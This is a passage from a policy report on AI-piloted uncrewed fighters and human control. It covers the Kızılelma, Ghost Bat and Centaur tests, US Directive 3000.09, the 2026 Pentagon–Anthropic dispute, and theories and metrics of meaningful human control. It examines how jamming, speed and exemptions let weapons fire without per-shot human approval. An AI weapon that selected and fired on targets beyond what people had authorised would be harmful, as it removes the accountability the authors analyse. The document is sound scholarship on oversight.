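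President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced on 19 November 2026 that the Kızılelma had entered service, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan hails Kızılelma drone as it enters service*. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* reports that Baykar had delivered three aircraft after 600 test and training sorties, but that the company did not specify which branch of the security forces received them. Baykar does not claim that all 600 sorties went perfectly. Even if they had, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 200, with 95% confidence. Indonesia, which has ordered 12 of the jets for delivery from 2028, will write its own rules of engagement for them, so Türkiye's policy on human approval may not apply to every Kızılelma.

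That policy is fairly loose. Türkiye's government called for human control, judgment and accountability to "remain central" in military AI in its 2025 *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*. Another Turkish statement that year endorsed meaningful human control by name. But in UN talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye's delegate said references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to an automatic UN transcript. She also wanted to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". She did not say whether self-protection could include firing a missile.

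Turkish officials have given firmer assurances about the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. After UN experts reported that it could attack in Libya without a data link to its operator, İsmail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence procurement agency, replied that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). His reply is weak evidence of how humans would control a fighter with long-range missiles.

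### The MQ-28 Ghost Bat

Australia's test is much better documented. Boeing (2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that one of its MQ-28 Ghost Bats had destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. Two crewed aircraft took part: an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a radar plane that watches a large area of sky and directs other aircraft.

The three aircraft took off from different places, and an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 in the air. The fighter's crew found, identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received permission from the E-7A and fired. Boeing describes this as evidence of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", but one crew supplied the target and another authorised the shot.

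That division of work is the test's best feature for human control. The person approving the shot had information from a crewed fighter as well as from the aircraft that would fire. An E-7A operator also sits at a console while someone else flies the plane, so they have more attention to spare than an F-22 pilot directing a CCA. But a radar plane is large, expensive and easy to detect when its radar is on. An enemy could attack it, force it to stay farther away or jam its links, and the MQ-28 would lose the operator who authorises its shots.

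The arrangement changed in a later test, when an MQ-28 released a small guided bomb after a Boeing operator at a ground station gave permission, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). People had designated the target, and the aircraft chose its release position. Boeing called the test successful but did not say whether the bomb hit.

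The Australian air force is still building up its Ghost Bat fleet. *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) announced contracts for six operational aircraft, and *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the air force expects to have ten by 2028. The missile test took only nine months from idea to execution, according to the detachment commander (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), so speed seems to have been a priority.

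In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described human control as a series of layers, from design and testing to training, rules of engagement and the choice of targets. The Woomera shot fits that description, but an attack that no person had specifically approved would also fit if the earlier layers were thorough enough.

### Centaur in a Gripen E

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an AI agent for air combat developed by the German defence company Helsing, three times in a Gripen E. Unlike the X-62A, the single-seat Gripen E is a standard front-line fighter, in production for the Swedish and Brazilian air forces. Saab (2025) says the jet's design made the flights possible because engineers can change its tactical software quickly without touching the software that keeps it safe to fly.

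According to Saab, the Gripen E handed control to the Centaur AI, which manoeuvred in combat beyond visual range and "cued the pilot to fire". *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (Airframer, 2025) reports that a safety pilot was on standby throughout. On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D, according to *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (TWZ).

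Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* conflicts with Saab's account. It reports that the first two flights took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third, which would make Centaur an adviser rather than a pilot. Saab's account is more believable because the company ran the flights, and Shephard may have confused simulated opponents with a simulated aircraft.

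The accounts also differ in how they describe the shots. Saab writes that Centaur cued the pilot, while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* writes that Centaur "issued fire commands" against the other Gripen. Both phrases could describe the same message on a cockpit display. A cue leaves the decision to fire with the pilot, but the software still chooses the moment. A pilot who has let Centaur fly the whole approach may find it hard to judge within a few seconds whether the cue is right.

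Helsing is now building its own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa. The company plans a first flight in early 2027 and an initial operational version in 2029 (Taylor, *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*, 2026). In September 2026 it reported that Centaur had repeatedly beaten human pilots in simulated air combat (n-tv, *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten*, 2026). As with the AlphaDogfight Trials, it is hard to draw conclusions about real combat from these results without knowing what information each side had.

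In 2022, Sweden, Germany and five other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. An uncrewed jet under a commander's orders would fall into the regulated group, even if no one approved each shot.

### China

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed several types of large uncrewed jet on trucks. State media presented some as wingmen for crewed fighters and others as air-superiority fighters. Any of them may have been finished jets, early prototypes or full-size models, so the parade is good evidence of China's ambitions but not of what its air force can use.

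The evidence is better for the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of one flying in formation with a J-20, its best-known stealth fighter. The video shows that the two can fly together, but not who was controlling the GJ-11 or how much its software could do. China has also developed a two-seat J-20, and many analysts expect the second crew member to direct uncrewed aircraft, which would ease the problem of a lone pilot having too many requests to answer.

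Chinese researchers have also published work on using machine learning for air combat. In 2023 a team led by Huang Juntao, at an aerodynamics research centre in Sichuan, described a dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft, one flown by software and the other by a person on the ground. The South China Morning Post reported that the software won in about 90 seconds. The result is more interesting than another simulator win because the aircraft were real. But the human was flying by remote control, with a delay and a limited view, so the fight is a poor guide to how the software would fare against a pilot in a cockpit. It also involved no decision about whether the opponent was a lawful target.

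China told the UN in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly, requiring among other things that they be impossible to stop once started. The ban would therefore not cover a fighter that can receive an order to return home, no matter how many targets its software had already chosen.

### Why competition might erode human control

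The Turkish, Australian, European and Chinese statements all endorse some form of human control, but none commits to having a person approve every shot. A person did give that approval in both Australian weapon tests. This is easy to require on a test range, where nobody is jamming the link and the target cannot shoot back. The concern is that an air force might drop the requirement in a war against an enemy that has already done so.

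Speed is the most familiar reason for dropping the requirement that a person approve each shot. If two jets approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second and one waits an extra ten seconds for a person to approve its shot, the jets will be six kilometres closer when it fires, and its opponent's missile may already be on the way. The delay matters in a sudden ambush, but in most long-range combat a person can approve the shot before either jet is in range.

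Jamming makes the requirement for human control harder to meet. Low prices do too, because an air force that can afford hundreds of uncrewed jets will struggle to find enough people to supervise them closely.

Rivals also cannot see each other's rules on human approval. Satellite images can show how many jets are on an airfield, but not whether their software waits for approval to fire, and an air force could change that setting overnight. In the UN talks, the Turkish delegate insisted that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code. Other governments are unlikely to be more willing to share theirs. An air force that keeps the approval requirement therefore has no good way to confirm that its enemy does too, and may plan as if it does not. If both sides do this, both may delegate the decision to fire to software, even though each would have preferred that neither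 did.

### Why commanders might keep it

Commanders have selfish reasons to resist. A weapon that fires without asking can hit their own aircraft, and how often it does so depends heavily on who else is in the sky. Suppose an uncrewed jet with a jammed link classifies contacts correctly 95% of the time and fires at everything it rates as hostile. Deep in enemy airspace it might meet 18 hostile aircraft and two friendly ones:

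| Where the jet meets 20 contacts | Hostile aircraft fired on | Friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy airspace: 18 hostile, 2 friendly | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Friendly airspace: 2 hostile, 18 friendly | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The jet fires on about 170 enemies for each friend in enemy airspace, but only about two for each friend near its own bases. A commander could reasonably let the jet decide whether to fire in enemy airspace and forbid this near the bases. The calculation leaves out airliners, and including them would make delegation look worse in both places.

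The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support this, since the US Air Force responded by tightening control over the batteries during the war. But the Army's earlier reliance on automatic mode is evidence against it, because confidence in the machine had weakened human control without any pressure from a rival's automation.

Alliances somewhat restrain how governments use these aircraft. NATO, which includes Türkiye, Germany and Sweden, adopted principles for military AI in 2021 that call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles are not legally binding and do not require human approval of each shot. Shared airspace is a more practical restraint, because a government is unlikely to let an ally's uncrewed jets fly among its own crews unless it knows when those jets may fire.

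It is also unclear how much an air force would lose by requiring human approval. The learned agents' best results come from simulators and test flights, and the target drones at Sinop and Woomera could not fight back. The outcome of a real air battle also depends on who has better radar, longer-ranged missiles, more aircraft and enough fuel. If those factors matter more than a delay of a few seconds, an air force would lose little by keeping the approval requirement.

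Competition will therefore probably weaken human control unevenly. The most likely change is that militaries will give broader approvals to jets flying where jamming is likely and few friendly aircraft are nearby, while keeping strict rules near friendly bases.

### When nobody is aboard the aircraft that is lost

Uncrewed fighters could also change how often crises turn into fighting. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals respond to a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The groups that lost a drone retaliated with more restraint. The scenarios were otherwise the same, so he could attribute the difference to the presence of a crew. He also checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases, which makes it more convincing than a wargame alone. But the players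 did not have to face grieving families or voters, as real leaders would.

A real crisis followed a similar course in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike about ten minutes before it was due. He said a general had told him 150 people might die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

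An Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, the lack of a crew on the drone made the Americans less eager to retaliate but also made the Iranians more willing to fire. Deaths do not always lead to retaliation, however. President Richard Nixon did not strike back in 1969 after North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane and killed all 31 people aboard.

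Either of these effects can easily outweigh the other. If losing an uncrewed jet is half as likely to cause retaliation as losing a crewed one, but uncrewed jets are lost three times as often, the number of retaliations rises by half. A threefold increase in losses is plausible because governments may well send uncrewed jets on patrols they would consider too dangerous for a pilot.

Most of this evidence concerns drones that people fly remotely. Software that decides to fire could also cause unintended escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame whose players represented the United States, China and other countries in a future Asian crisis in which autonomous systems were common. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game cannot show how likely that is, but the danger is plausible.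 If an uncrewed jet shot down a pilot, the pilot's government would have to decide whether the other side had ordered the attack or its software had made a mistake. The other side would have a reason to blame the software even if it had ordered the attack.

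## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows weapons that choose their own targets, but most of them need approval from senior officials first. The directive does not require a human to approve every shot from an armed drone, although many people believe it does. The Air Force's promise that a human will decide on every weapon release from a CCA is therefore stricter than the directive.

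On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. There is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), appears to still be in force.

### Definitions

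The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class such as a model of aircraft.

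The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select its own targets once activated, even if a human can veto the attack. It calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if the design lets the operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits this description.

Missiles that home in on a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The seeker can still find the wrong aircraft, as in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

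### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment could come from an officer who chose the area, time and kind of target hours before the shot.

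Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The mistaken belief that it requires human approval of each shot may persist because officials describe current practice in similar terms. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but the directive does not require that practice.

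The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such controls might have helped the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that one would fire. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

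Testers must also try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. No announced CCA test has done this. The directive lists jamming, false signals and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but has no separate rule for lost link. Officials have to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and they decide what is acceptable.

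### Senior review and its exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before the weapon enters service.

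At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they consider the test results, whether operators understand the system's limitations, and whether anyone will monitor the system for new causes of failure. Tests and exercises do not require the second review, so the 2026 CCA missile shots would not have needed it.

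The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The other two are operator-supervised weapons used for defence against materiel targets. One kind defends bases with people in them and crewed aircraft, ships or vehicles, and the other defends uncrewed vehicles and vessels deployed on operations.

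The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser in one respect. To be exempt, a weapon defending a base or a crewed aircraft must be intercepting an attack that is time-critical or threatens to overwhelm the defences. The directive sets no such condition for defending an uncrewed jet. An enemy fighter 40 kilometres away might launch a missile at any moment, so a programme office could describe shooting first as defence. An incoming missile is clearly materiel, and a fighter probably is too, but the directive does not address the pilot inside it.

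The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply to weapons with a waiver or an exemption.

Outsiders can't check how officials apply the directive. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Defense Department spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying very little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon may have reviewed the CCAs, or it may have classed them as semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.

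### Three ways to arm an uncrewed fighter

The table applies the 2023 text to three hypothetical versions of the same jet.

| What the jet may fire at | Classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the jet has no autonomous mode |
| Any aircraft of a listed type inside a box that the operator drew | Autonomous, even if the operator has a veto | Needed before development and before service |
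| Anything that attacks it, without approval | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if someone can stop it | Not needed if it is supervised and the target is materiel |

In the first version, the jet is semi-autonomous even if the software found the aircraft, identified it and proposed the shot, and the operator took only two seconds to agree. It is also semi-autonomous if the operator picks a pair of aircraft and the software decides which of the two to shoot, because the pair is a specific target group.

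A jet with an autonomous mode would need senior review even if nobody planned to use that mode often. This could cause problems for the CCA programme, which wants engineers to be able to replace the mission software in hours. An update could add an autonomous mode to a jet that had none, so someone would have to check every version.

In the second version, the operator has defined a class of targets but selected none of them. The Air Force's phrase "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either of the first two versions, although only the second needs senior review. Without approval, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. A commander who was losing aircraft would therefore need the senior officials' approval or the deputy secretary's waiver to widen the parameters from one track to a whole area.

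Whether the third version needs senior review depends heavily on the link to its operator. If the operator can watch the jet defend itself and call off the shot, the exemption for uncrewed vehicles probably applies. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can call off the shot. Designers could make the jet hold its fire whenever the link drops, which would keep it within the exemption but leave it unable to shoot back when jammed. If they let it keep firing, a programme office might argue that the jet is still operator-supervised because its design lets the operator intervene when the link works. This argument seems weak for a jet that its designers expect to fight while jammed, and it seems safer to read the directive as requiring senior review.

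Even with a working link, the operator may have little time to stop a mistaken shot after launch. A missile averaging 900 metres per second covers nine kilometres in ten seconds. In that time, the operator would have to notice the mistake and send an abort command, and the missile would have to be able to receive it.

### Legal reviews and retrained software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review the purchase or modification of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

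Lawyers can examine an ordinary bomb's design and test results, and their conclusion will usually hold for as long as the bomb is in service. If a fighter chooses its own targets, they also need to know how often its software mistakes civilian aircraft for military ones. Tests measure that error rate for one version of the software, so the result may not apply to later versions.

The directive requires a new senior review only if a new version of a system differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval, and it doesn't specify how large a rise in errors would be substantial. For example, software retrained to recognise a new enemy fighter might learn to do so but also mistake one airliner in 500 for a bomber, up from one in 5,000, while the jet's mission, area and intended targets stay the same. The directive also requires a legal review of a "modification" but doesn't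 specify whether retraining is one.

By the rule of three, testers would need about 15,000 varied encounters without an error to be 95% confident that a new version misidentifies fewer than one airliner in 5,000. A simulator could run those overnight, but the reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulated airliners resembled real ones.

The directive's retesting rules suit conventional software better than neural networks. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not degraded its critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states", which might include searching, tracking or being ready to fire. But retraining a network can change which aircraft it classifies as hostile without adding a new state. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. This could catch the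 problem, but only if the people monitoring the jet compare its classifications with what the aircraft turned out to be.

Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour, such as misidentifying airliners. But each fix creates a version that the lawyers have not examined, unless they approve in advance a set of tests that every new version must pass.

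The Pentagon has been trying to speed up some reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the information they need. The memo also bars repeat safety reviews of the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The memo doesn't cover fighters, but a similar rule for them would raise the same question about retraining.

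### The Pentagon and Congress in 2026

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court and in October was seeking a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased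 LLM rules*, an article in The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet.

The dispute was about general-purpose AI models, not the agents that fly fighters. But because Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons, a supplier's contract could have been stricter than government policy. Trump's June memorandum works against such limits by ordering national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on.

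In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. In the new text, NDTV reports, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks of rewriting the directive. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops.

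Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would write the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. A jet that keeps choosing targets after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with those rules. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could reveal recurring faults before they kill anyone. But the Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the checking, and the department had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

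The House committee's bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon plans to set up the command by October 2027, but that support for it in the defence bill looks doubtful.

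KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Such monitoring is one of the directive's main safeguards for software that changes after review. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

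### Arguments about flexibility

The best case for a flexible standard comes from missile defence. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would have outlawed Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, who has criticised how the Army used that mode, still supports it against ballistic missiles. The directive's word "appropriate" lets officials require less human involvement when a crew has seconds to defend a base than when a pilot has a minute to identify an aircraft.

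Critics object that the directive's call for "appropriate" human judgment sets no minimum. In its *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch credits the Pentagon with taking its procedures seriously but calls the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thinks the revision was meant to make these weapons easier to field. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports a similar view among experts. The revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and included a flowchart of the review process. Clear instructions can encourage a programme office that had avoided autonomous weapons because it did not know how to get one approved.

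The critics' case is stronger for fighters than for missile defence. In most long-range combat, a person has time to approve a shot, so a minimum standard for air-to-air attacks would restrict the Air Force fairly little while the communications link works. The Pentagon could set such a standard without changing the rules for Patriot. Under the present directive, the Pentagon writes the standard, applies it and does not disclose the results.

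Some of the debate is about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update them rather than replace them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, so it might not cover a program on a radar plane that labelled an airliner as a bomber and sent that track to a CCA. If the CCA then fired, it would count as semi-autonomous because an operator had accepted the track.

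## What meaningful human control requires

Under the US directive, an operator who spends two seconds accepting a mislabelled track still counts as having selected the target. The proposed standard of "meaningful human control" would require more of that operator, and of the people who built the software and wrote the orders. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group with the same name as the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons.

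### From a doctrine note to four elements

In early 2013 the British government had two positions on armed drones. A defence minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 note on military doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking a person. According to the note, this would be legal if the software properly assessed what the law of war required.

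In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued that a person always sets some limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, and that this was "clearly not sufficient human control". The US Air Force's phrase "within pilot-defined parameters" is open to the same objection. Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each attack. The operator would have to know why the software had proposed a target and what was around the target, and then take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

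Article 36 (2016) expanded this into four elements for a UN meeting three years later. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and its users must be able to understand how it works. The user needs accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and where it will operate. A person must make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time. Finally, the commander and the people who produce and maintain the weapon must be accountable.

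The word "individual" matters because the law of war requires a judgement about each attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the idea of an attack until one order covered an entire province for an afternoon. The group accepts that a single attack can hit several vehicles in a small area that the commander knows well. If the vehicles are spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what is near each one, and the law does not specify how wide the area can be before a single judgement becomes unreasonable. In places of equal complexity, the commander always has less control over an attack that covers a larger area or lasts longer.

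### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to work out what "meaningful human control" means, starting from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may not meet the first condition, because they may see a good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and apply both conditions to the person and the weapon together.

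The tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Whether it meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal.

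The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon understand what it can do and accept that others may blame them for what it does. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing he would drive.

The tracing condition requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commanders might accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. In that case, no one satisfies the condition, even though everyone meant well.

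This account allows a weapon to fire without a person approving each shot. It even counts a weapon as under control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon is responding to the commander's reasons and there is someone to blame. Control in this sense is necessary for acceptable use but does not guarantee it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, in which the weapon must respond to the reasons people ought to have, regardless of their actual reasons. It also warns that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to follow their deeper ones.

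### Attempts to measure control

An engineer still needs to know how much control is enough. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score. They designed it for cyber weapons, but its five parts also apply to a jet: how well its users understand it (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), have time to intervene (T) and can audit its actions afterwards (A). Each part gets a value from 0 to 1:

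score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian, and on R, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm:

pass mark = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

With R set at 15, the pass mark is 0.98 when all targets are civilian, but it would be about 0.32 in airspace where π was 0.05. A jet that could not receive an order to stop but was otherwise perfect would score 0.70, so it would pass in that airspace.

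Because a good total can hide a weak part, Nayak and colleagues also set a minimum for each part. The minimum for override is 0.93, but a weapon scores only 0.5 if the order to stop depends on a channel that may be unavailable. Any uncrewed jet with a link that an enemy can jam would therefore fail, even in empty airspace. This result depends on numbers that they chose themselves. They admit that the weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Such a ratio also assumes a common unit for harm and advantage, and none exists.

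Another approach is to watch people use an automated machine and ask them how much control they had. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a car simulator. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one mode, the driver and the software both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering.

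The researchers had predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they rated their control, the car's behaviour or their own responsibility. Only one was confirmed. The more the driver and the software worked against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. That result could be chance, since 15 independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one result this strong about 19% of the time. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on pilots' reports that they felt in control.

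George and colleagues call their results preliminary, and a fighter pilot cannot keep a hand on the controls of several distant jets. There is even less evidence about the screens and buttons such a pilot would use. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) found no empirical studies establishing what an interface for intervening in an AI system needs. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes meaningful human control as "not yet a validated interface" and calls for tests with real operators over the kind of link they would have in war, because a stop button that works over a perfect link may be useless over a jammed one.

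### A five-minute authorisation

Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter authorises an uncrewed jet to attack any hostile aircraft in a square of sky 50 kilometres on each side for the next five minutes. A radar plane has reported no civil traffic nearby. The link to the jet works, and the pilot has trained with this version of its software and knows which aircraft it tends to confuse.

Scholars disagree about this case. Peter Asaro, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, so the authorisation would fail his test. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that present procedures ensure that commanders understand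 such a weapon. In this case the pilot does understand it, so the tracing condition is met. The tracking condition is also met if the jet can distinguish hostile aircraft from others.

For Article 36, the answer depends on how many attacks the authorisation covers. If one enemy formation flies into the square, shooting at its four aircraft could reasonably count as a single attack. But if an unrelated aircraft appears three minutes later, shooting at it looks like a new attack that needs its own judgement.

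After one minute, an airliner turns to avoid a storm and flies into the square. At 250 metres per second it can cross 50 kilometres in 200 seconds, so it could enter and leave before the authorisation expires. The pilot's information is now out of date, so the pilot no longer meets Article 36's requirement for an informed user.

Tracking fails only if the jet would fire at the airliner. If all the airliners in its training data flew high along published routes, the classifier may have learned to recognise the route instead of the aircraft, as the other program learned to recognise snow, and may rate the diverted airliner as hostile. The pilot authorised attacks on hostile aircraft, so the jet would be following the order as its software applied it, but defeating the order's purpose. Tracking would have failed even before the airliner arrived, because the jet would have fired on any airliner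 in that position, but nobody would have noticed if the storm had been somewhere else.

Designers can reduce this risk by changing the jet's surroundings as well as its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The equivalent for an AI-piloted fighter is closed airspace, provided civil aircraft stay out of it.

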